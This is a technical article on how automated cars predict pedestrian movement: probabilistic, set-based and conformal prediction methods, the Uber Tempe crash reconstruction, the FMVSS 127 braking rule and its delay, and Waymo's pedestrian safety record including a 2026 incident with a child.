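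In one recording, the driver saw the pedestrian and braked. Predicting 1.5 s ahead, a constant-velocity filter still gave a collision risk of 66% and a switching model 56%, while a model that used the driver's gaze stayed below 10%. In another recording, which represented a collision, the gaze-based model's estimate peaked above 18%. A threshold between 10% and 18% would have separated the two recordings, but two recordings are too few to choose one.

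A planner can also apply the limit to every point of a planned route. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small drone flying around a walking person. The planner builds routes from points with times attached, and rejects any point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. To account for the drone's own errors, it enlarges the drone in its calculations by the furthest the drone could stray from its planned route.

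When a planner limits the collision risk at each step, the risk over the whole route can still be higher than that limit. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten steps and the steps are independent, the total is 8.6%. If the same rare movement by the person causes the collision at every step, the total is 0.9%. Fisac and colleagues approximate the total risk by the highest risk at any single step, because a person's successive positions are strongly related. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, but the drone replans continually and can react when the risk rises.

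The result also depends on the shape of the predicted distribution. In the example, the Kalman filter's position uncertainty is 0.50 m with the car 35 m away and about 0.27 m at 19 m. For someone standing at the kerb, 1 m from the car's path, the same uncertainty gives a 2.3% probability of being in the path at 35 m and 0.01% at 19 m. With a 1% limit, the car would slow down at 35 m but continue at 19 m. The 0.01% is far too low, because a normal distribution centred on a standing person does not account for the chance that they decide to step out.

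### Slowing down to learn what the pedestrian intends

A planner that acts only on the most likely future can leave the car unable to avoid a collision if that future doesn't happen. Bai, Cai and colleagues give an example in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (2015), in which a pedestrian has a 51% chance of staying on the pavement. A car that plans only for that outcome accelerates to pass. New measurements then raise the probability of crossing from 49% to 65%, but by then the car is going too fast to stop.

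Their alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is each pedestrian's goal, which may be a building entrance, a bus stop or simply standing still. The car's computer repeats these steps three times a second:

1. It compares each pedestrian's latest movement with the movement expected for each goal, and updates the probabilities of the goals.
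2. It searches a tree of possible futures. Each branch combines an action (accelerate, keep speed or slow down) with what the sensors might then measure, and updates the probabilities again.
3. It scores each branch with a large penalty for coming too close to someone, a reward for reaching the destination, and small penalties for driving slowly and for changing speed.
4. It carries out only the first action of the best plan.

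Because the search includes future measurements, slowing down is valued more highly when it gives the car time to gather more evidence of what the pedestrian will do. The full search tree is too large to search, since there are about 10³¹ possible measurements at each step. The planning algorithm, DESPOT, samples a limited number of scenarios and keeps only the branches that occur in them.

In the braking example, if the car starts braking lightly at the beginning, at 2 m/s² after its 0.5 s reaction time, the last moment for deciding on an emergency stop moves from 1.15 s to 1.76 s. The pedestrian reaches the kerb at 1.49 s, so the car has about a quarter of a second to observe whether they stop there, which is roughly how long a switching filter needs to detect a stop. If they do stop, the car has slowed unnecessarily from 50 to about 41 km/h, but an emergency stop would have been much worse.

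Bai and colleagues tested the planner on a golf cart in a university plaza. In one test, a pedestrian slowed and stopped to make a phone call. The cart kept slowing even after standing still had become the pedestrian's most likely intention, and accelerated only once the uncertainty about that intention was small.

Bai and colleagues also ran more than 10,000 simulated trials comparing the POMDP planner with a simple controller that reacts only to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. The planner had a near-miss rate of 0.43%, compared with 1.92% for the reactive controller, and reached its destination in 39 s instead of 48 s. The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded paths and could not react to the cart. Bai and colleagues also point out that the reactive controller was a weak baseline.

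The cart drove at no more than 1.5 m/s, but a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m between plans at three plans a second. This method is therefore better suited to choosing a moderate speed early than to triggering an emergency stop.

### Trusting the model less after a surprise

A predictor may have no information about a puddle ahead, or its list of destinations may not include the one a pedestrian is heading for. Fisac and colleagues have the drone estimate how well its model currently explains the person's movement. The model gives each possible step a probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step, and β is the model confidence. A high β makes the direct route almost certain, while a β near zero makes every step about equally likely.

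The program keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every observed step. Suppose there are only two values, 10 and 0.05, equally likely at first, and that a person with a distant goal straight ahead can step 1 m forward, back, left or right. After three steps forward, the probability that β is 10 rises to 98%. One step to the side then reduces it to about 1%, because that step is almost impossible if β is 10. The predicted positions spread out, and the planner keeps further away from the person.

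Fisac and colleagues tested this on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive model did about as well as models with a fixed high or low confidence. When people went around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone kept a greater distance and arrived sooner. When they walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. A 2026 successor, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, speeds up the calculation with specialised hardware.

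For a car, the main weakness is that the confidence falls only after the pedestrian does something unexpected. It stays high while someone walks steadily along the pavement, 0.5 m from the kerb. If they then turn towards the road at normal speed, they enter the car's path after 1.1 s, but a car at 50 km/h needs 1.37 s. Walking steadily until then does not rule out such a turn.

### Everywhere the pedestrian could reach

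A planner can calculate every position a pedestrian could reach, rather than assigning probabilities, and keep the car out of all of them. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) sets default limits of 0.6 m/s² for acceleration and 2 m/s for speed. Under the acceleration limit, the person's centre after t seconds must lie in a disc around the position that constant velocity predicts, with a radius of ½·0.6·t² plus an allowance for measurement errors. The 2 m/s limit shrinks this area by ruling out some positions that the person could reach only by moving faster. As long as the person stays within both limits, a car that avoids the whole area cannot hit them.

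The method also uses traffic rules to shrink the area. It assumes that pedestrians stay on pavements and on crossings where they have priority. If someone breaks a rule, the method drops that rule for them, which enlarges the area and leaves the car less room. If someone cannot stop before the road without exceeding the limits, the area extends onto the road. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool for such predictions, applies and drops traffic rules in the same way for other road users.

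Koschi and colleagues checked the areas they predicted without using traffic rules against recordings, looking 2 s ahead. The areas contained every recorded position of 11 pedestrians filmed from a car and of 389 in Zürich. The Zürich result is more convincing because the allowance for errors in measured speed was only 0.15 m/s. For the recordings from the car, the allowance was up to 1.5 m/s, which adds up to 3 m to the area's radius after 2 s.

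The default limits can make the car brake needlessly. Decelerating at 0.6 m/s², someone walking at 1.34 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop. The pedestrian in the example is 1.5 m from the kerb after 0.38 s, so the method then treats them as certain to enter the road. People can stop much more sharply, and the car would brake for everyone who does.

The same limit may be too low for someone standing at the kerb. A person who accelerates at 0.6 m/s² moves 0.56 m in 1.37 s. Even with a body radius of 0.35 m added, they do not reach the car's path, so the car is allowed to pass at full speed. But the people Quintero and colleagues studied covered 0.47 m in their first second, which takes about 0.9 m/s² from rest. At that rate, they would reach the path within 1.37 s. Raising the limit to 2 m/s² would cover such starts, but a car at 50 km/h would then have to slow down for anyone standing within about 1.1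 m of the kerb. On a busy street, this leads to the freezing robot problem.

Using traffic rules in the prediction reduces needless stops, but the prediction then reacts late to people who break them. In one recording, the method predicted that a pedestrian who had just stepped onto the road would stay near its edge. It predicted a full crossing only half a second later, after the pedestrian took another step. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

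In another scenario, a pedestrian was already on a crossing against a red light. A car at 13.8 m/s could avoid them only by swerving into the next lane, but a car that had slowed beforehand by about 5 km/h, to 12.5 m/s, could still stop.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the method to road users who may be hidden from view. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) learns the areas from recorded paths and calculates a separate one for each type of behaviour, to make them smaller.

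### Setting the safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a circle around the predicted position that contains the pedestrian's actual position with a guaranteed probability. It works with any predictor and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. An engineer runs the predictor on recorded pedestrians that it was not trained on and sorts the errors by size. With 99 errors, a circle whose radius is the 95th smallest error will contain the next pedestrian's position with a probability of at least 95%, because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of them are within the radius.

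For K errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the rule takes the error with rank (K + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up. If that rank exceeds K, there is too little data and the radius is infinite.

A planner needs the guarantee to hold for the whole path, so *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted failure rate by the number of steps. For 12 steps, 5% becomes 0.42% per step, and calculating a radius at that rate takes at least 239 recorded prediction errors for each step. With exactly 239, the radius at each step is the largest error, so one unusual pedestrian can determine it.

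Another option is to record only the largest error along each path. This needs just 19 paths for a 95% guarantee, but it gives every step the same radius, which is too wide for the first few steps.

The car then keeps its usual distance plus the radius from each predicted position. Lindemann and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the distance rule in 1 of 100 runs, when up to 5 were allowed. To keep the problem solvable, they departed from the theory by using the smallest radius found for each step and by penalizing violations of the distance rule instead of forbidding them. In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, the circles contained 498 of 500 paths, more than the 475 required. The method is this cautious mainly because it splits the allowed failure rate across the steps, even though errors at successive steps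 tend to occur together.

Avineri and colleagues' best network misplaced almost 10% of pedestrians by more than 1 m after 2.4 s, so a circle that contains 95% of actual positions at that horizon must have a radius of more than 1 m. A circle that large around a pedestrian predicted to stop at the kerb extends into the car's path.

The 95% is also an average over all pedestrians. If 5% of them step out unexpectedly and the rest walk as predicted, a radius that covers only the rest satisfies the guarantee but fails for the people the car most needs to avoid. Engineers can calculate a separate radius for each type of situation, but they then need enough recordings of each type.

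### When the car changes how people walk

The ranking argument holds only if the new pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how people walk, which they consider approximately true for a cautious car. But a smaller radius lets the car pass closer to people, who then react differently, so the recorded errors no longer apply.

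Adaptive conformal prediction updates the radius during the drive, widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each success. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses these radii to block unsafe actions in a POMDP planner. The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so a car could meet a 95% target over a whole day even if all of its misses occurred in a few dangerous encounters.

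Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate in rounds. In each round they record how others react to the current controller, calculate new radii and run the controller with them, until the radii stop changing. In simulations with two and three road users, this improved the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The radii converge only if a small change in one round's radii causes a smaller change in the next round's, and the guarantee applies to the final radii.

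Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin in every round for the largest change in behaviour that the new plan could cause. When the recalibrated radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the next one is

(q + κ·r) / (1 + κ)

κ is the most the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre the radius changes. If r is 2 m, q is 1 m and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 m. If q stays at 1 m, the one after is 1.11 m, so the car becomes less cautious gradually and never by more than the evidence supports.

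The test used a simulated pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was for 90% of paths to stay within the radius.

| Method | Radius | Share of paths within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once, without interaction | About 0.54 m | Near zero |
| Recalibrated in each round without an extra margin | Varies | Near zero in early rounds, then recovers |
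| Recalibrated with the extra margin | About 0.78 m | At least the 90% target |

A path outside the radius may not lead to a collision, since this pedestrian moves out of the way. The more serious limitation is the assumption behind κ that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. A slightly slower car can make a person cross instead of waiting, and near that decision no useful value of κ exists. Each round also used 1,000 runs, which would be much harder to collect on a street than in a simulator.

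Other researchers address changes that the car does not cause. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines generative models with conformal prediction that allows for differences between the recordings and the current environment. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller for situations unlike those in the training data.

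### Driving networks without a pedestrian path

An end-to-end driving network takes sensor data as input and outputs the car's path or its steering and braking. It does not have to produce a predicted path for any pedestrian. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Tesla's system as an end-to-end network that uses camera images and learns from the company's fleet, and Waymo's as a chain of modules that engineers can test separately. However, in Waymo's own 2025 account, one component both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, so the distinction is less clear.

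If a network outputs a braking decision but no predicted path, engineers cannot measure a prediction error, calculate a conformal radius or limit a collision probability. After a failure to brake, they also cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that they would stop, or gave too little weight to the collision risk. Training the network to output predicted paths as well helps with diagnosis, but does not guarantee that its braking depends on them.

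Engineers still have to test how the whole car drives. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous crossings, they need about 3,000 independent crossings without a failure. They have to repeat the test when they retrain the network. Recorded drives are a poor substitute because the people in them cannot react to what the network does.

Some developers constrain the network with rules. Aurora, which develops automated trucks, does this to keep its learned predictions consistent with the rules of driving, according to Abdel Madjid and colleagues. A separate safety check goes further because it can reject the network's plan. The test vehicle of Pan and colleagues has such a check, with its own lidar. A check that relied on the network's detections would miss any pedestrians the network missed.

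The check needs its own prediction to decide when to brake, because waiting until the pedestrian is in the car's path would be too late. The constant-velocity model is a reasonable choice, since learned predictors were hardly better up to about 1.6 s ahead in the Aachen recordings. Because the check brakes for everyone on a collision course, it will sometimes stop the car for a pedestrian who was about to stop at the kerb. The network can make these stops rare by slowing the car earlier.

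## What has happened on public roads

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, used data from the car to reconstruct what its software had detected and predicted in the 5.6 seconds before impact.

### Tempe, second by second

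The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, in the right-hand lane. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. It was dark, but street lamps lit the road. Herzberg had left the median strip and was walking from the car's left to its right, 116 m from the nearest crosswalk.

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. The usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to follow that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its positions from before the change.

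| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
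| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to pass the object on the right, the side Herzberg was walking towards. By 1.2 s this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. At 0.2 s it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The supervisor took the steering wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 s after the impact.

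### Which faults were faults of prediction

Herzberg's path was not hard to predict. The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that she walked about 9 m between the first detection and the impact, at an average of roughly 1.6 m/s. If her pace was steady, a constant-velocity model given one second of her positions would have predicted, more than four seconds before the collision, that she would be in the car's lane when the car reached her.

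That would have left plenty of time to stop. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. With these limits, a full stop from 72 km/h takes about 42 m, which the car covers in 2.1 s at that speed. Even a correct prediction 2.5 s before impact would have been early enough.

The system ignored Herzberg's past positions, which was a prediction fault. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, and an object with no measured speed appears stationary.

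The software's assumed goals were also at fault. At 3.9 s and 2.5 s, it had kept the same class long enough to have some past positions, but it still predicted movement along the lane. At 2.5 s it had only 0.1 s of history, in which Herzberg had moved about 16 cm, little more than a typical measurement error. Keeping the full history would have helped only if the software had then given her sideways movement more weight than its assumption that bicycles follow lanes.

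Uber's software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had reason to know that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

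Other faults lay outside prediction:

- **Classification.** The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not settle on what she was.
- **The decision to brake.** Uber feared false alarms, so the software waited one second in any emergency that needed more than its normal braking. After that it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, and not to make the impact less severe.
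- **The backup.** Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands.
- **Supervision.** The supervisor was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time on the move looking down. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the videos of its supervisors.

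The one-second delay made the crash worse, but the late prediction mattered more. If the software had begun to brake at 1.2 s, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation does not show how the software would handle a different unexpected crossing.

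### What ordinary emergency braking can do

Volvo also simulated the crash with its own automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before the impact and braked 1.4 s before it. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. AEB can therefore prevent a collision without stopping the car before the crossing point.

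These results are a best case, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors, a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and detection at 50 m. In the video from the car's front camera, Herzberg became visible only about 2 s before the impact, when the car was roughly 40 m away. The NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the video suggests, but a camera-based braking system can use only what its camera records.

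Preliminary results from tests of model year 2025 cars show that their automatic emergency braking systems still have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported these results in a press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but gave no failure rates.

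High speed makes prediction harder as well as braking, because the car has to decide earlier. At 72 km/h, the car in the earlier example must decide when a walking pedestrian is 2.4 m from the collision point, compared with 1.4 m at 30 km/h, so it will brake more often for people who were about to stop.

### The US braking rule and its delay

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking (AEB), including pedestrian detection, and sets performance requirements for it. The systems must work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The pedestrian limit is close to the speed of the car in Tempe.

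Cars have to avoid pedestrians in several test scenarios, at increasing speeds. In one, an obstruction hides the pedestrian before they cross. NHTSA corrected an error in this test in an amendment that took effect in January 2025. Lawsuits and a freeze on the rule followed. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that automakers did not know whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect.

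On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major automakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a check that a system can detect its own malfunctions. The proposal is not final, and the public has 60 days from its official publication to comment. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking.

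The safety coalition Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary on the same day. In the coalition's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), its president, Cathy Chase, pointed out that the original rule already gave the industry more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also found it inconsistent for the government to delay the rule while speeding up the approval of automated cars, which depend on automatic braking.

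The 90% figure does not rebut the agency's argument, because it counts cars with any form of AEB, while the rule requires performance that current systems do not reliably reach in NHTSA's tests. Nor does the success of automated cars prove that ordinary ones could pass, because automated cars often carry lidar, which works in the dark. The stronger argument against the delay is that the requirement would save lives. NHTSA's own conservative estimate, cited by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, is hundreds a year, though this includes everyone on the road, not only pedestrians. The agency could also have kept the date for the easier tests and delayed only those at high speed and in the dark.

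### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo's robotaxis provide the most evidence on how automated cars behave around pedestrians. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo's rate was 93% lower.

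The difference is too large to be chance, even though the count is only seven. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 3 to 14, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 97%.

The result depends more on the human figure of 93, which Waymo calculates in several steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
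2. It divides the number of vehicles in these crashes by the miles that people drove there.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.
4. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, according to a national estimate, people never report to the police.

The last step is the least certain, because reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human figure would be about 63 and Waymo's reduction 89%, so the conclusion would be the same. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it has no hourly data on human driving.

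The human benchmark varies greatly between cities. For injury crashes of all kinds, Waymo reports a rate 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Its cars had similar rates in both cities, 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles is not enough, and that the quality of a comparison depends on how well it matches places, roads and conditions.

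An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the overall result. Researchers read the crash reports from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The institute gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

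IIHS found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Los Angeles (71%), the opposite of Waymo's results. IIHS counted all reportable crashes, while Waymo's city figures here cover only injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure.

Critics also object to the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA calls the average driver far too low a bar because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it measures the effect on traffic as it is today, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be elsewhere. IIHS points out that companies do not have to report their mileage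 and only Waymo does, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors.

The record reflects the performance of the whole car, including its sensors, choice of speed and brakes, so it does not show how much of the reduction comes from predicting pedestrians well. A car that always drove slowly past people could achieve a similar result with a poor predictor.

### A child behind a double-parked car

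On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, within two blocks of an elementary school during the morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked cars were nearby, according to NHTSA's (2026) notice opening its investigation. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that the car hit the child at less than 6 mph (10 km/h).

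After a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school, the child stood up at once and walked to the sidewalk. Waymo later reported minor injuries. Police say the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, while Waymo says its car performed as planned (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). Waymo also says the car detected the child and slowed down (The Washington Times, 2026). According to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, it was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

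NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The agency is examining whether the car was driving cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time, according to ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026). The NTSB is investigating separately.

Waymo's account covers the car's response after the child appeared, while the agency's question is about how the car was driving before that. A car can brake as well as possible and still have been going too fast beforehand.

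A calculation shows why the earlier moment matters more. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car at 2.5 m/s and becomes visible 6 m ahead of an automated car and 1 m to the side of its 2 m wide path. The car decides to brake as soon as the child appears, needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Car's speed | Distance needed to stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | Hits the child at 50 km/h, before the brakes act |
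| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | Hits the child at 23 km/h |
| 25 km/h | 6.5 m | Hits the child at 10 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | Stops with 1.3 m to spare |

No path predictor can improve these numbers, because the car already brakes as soon as it sees the child. A predictor that needs time to observe the child makes them worse. If a car travelling at 30 km/h waits 0.2 s to measure the child's speed before braking, it hits the child at about 29 km/h instead of 23. When someone appears this close, the car should brake based on their position alone, as the separate safety computer of Pan and colleagues can.

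A predictor can allow for people it has not seen. Koschi and Althoff's set-based method, for example, includes road users who may be hidden from view. With 6 m of clear road beyond the parked car's edge, the car in the example could stop for anyone who ran out if it drove no faster than about 24 km/h. If it could see only 3 m ahead, the limit would be 14 km/h.

A planner can apply a rule like this without estimating where children are likely to be, but applying it beside every parked car would make driving very slow. A kilometre takes about 80 seconds longer at 24 km/h than at 50 km/h. The planner therefore has to estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden behind a given car. A school at drop-off time, a crossing guard and other children on the pavement all raise that probability before any child steps into the road.
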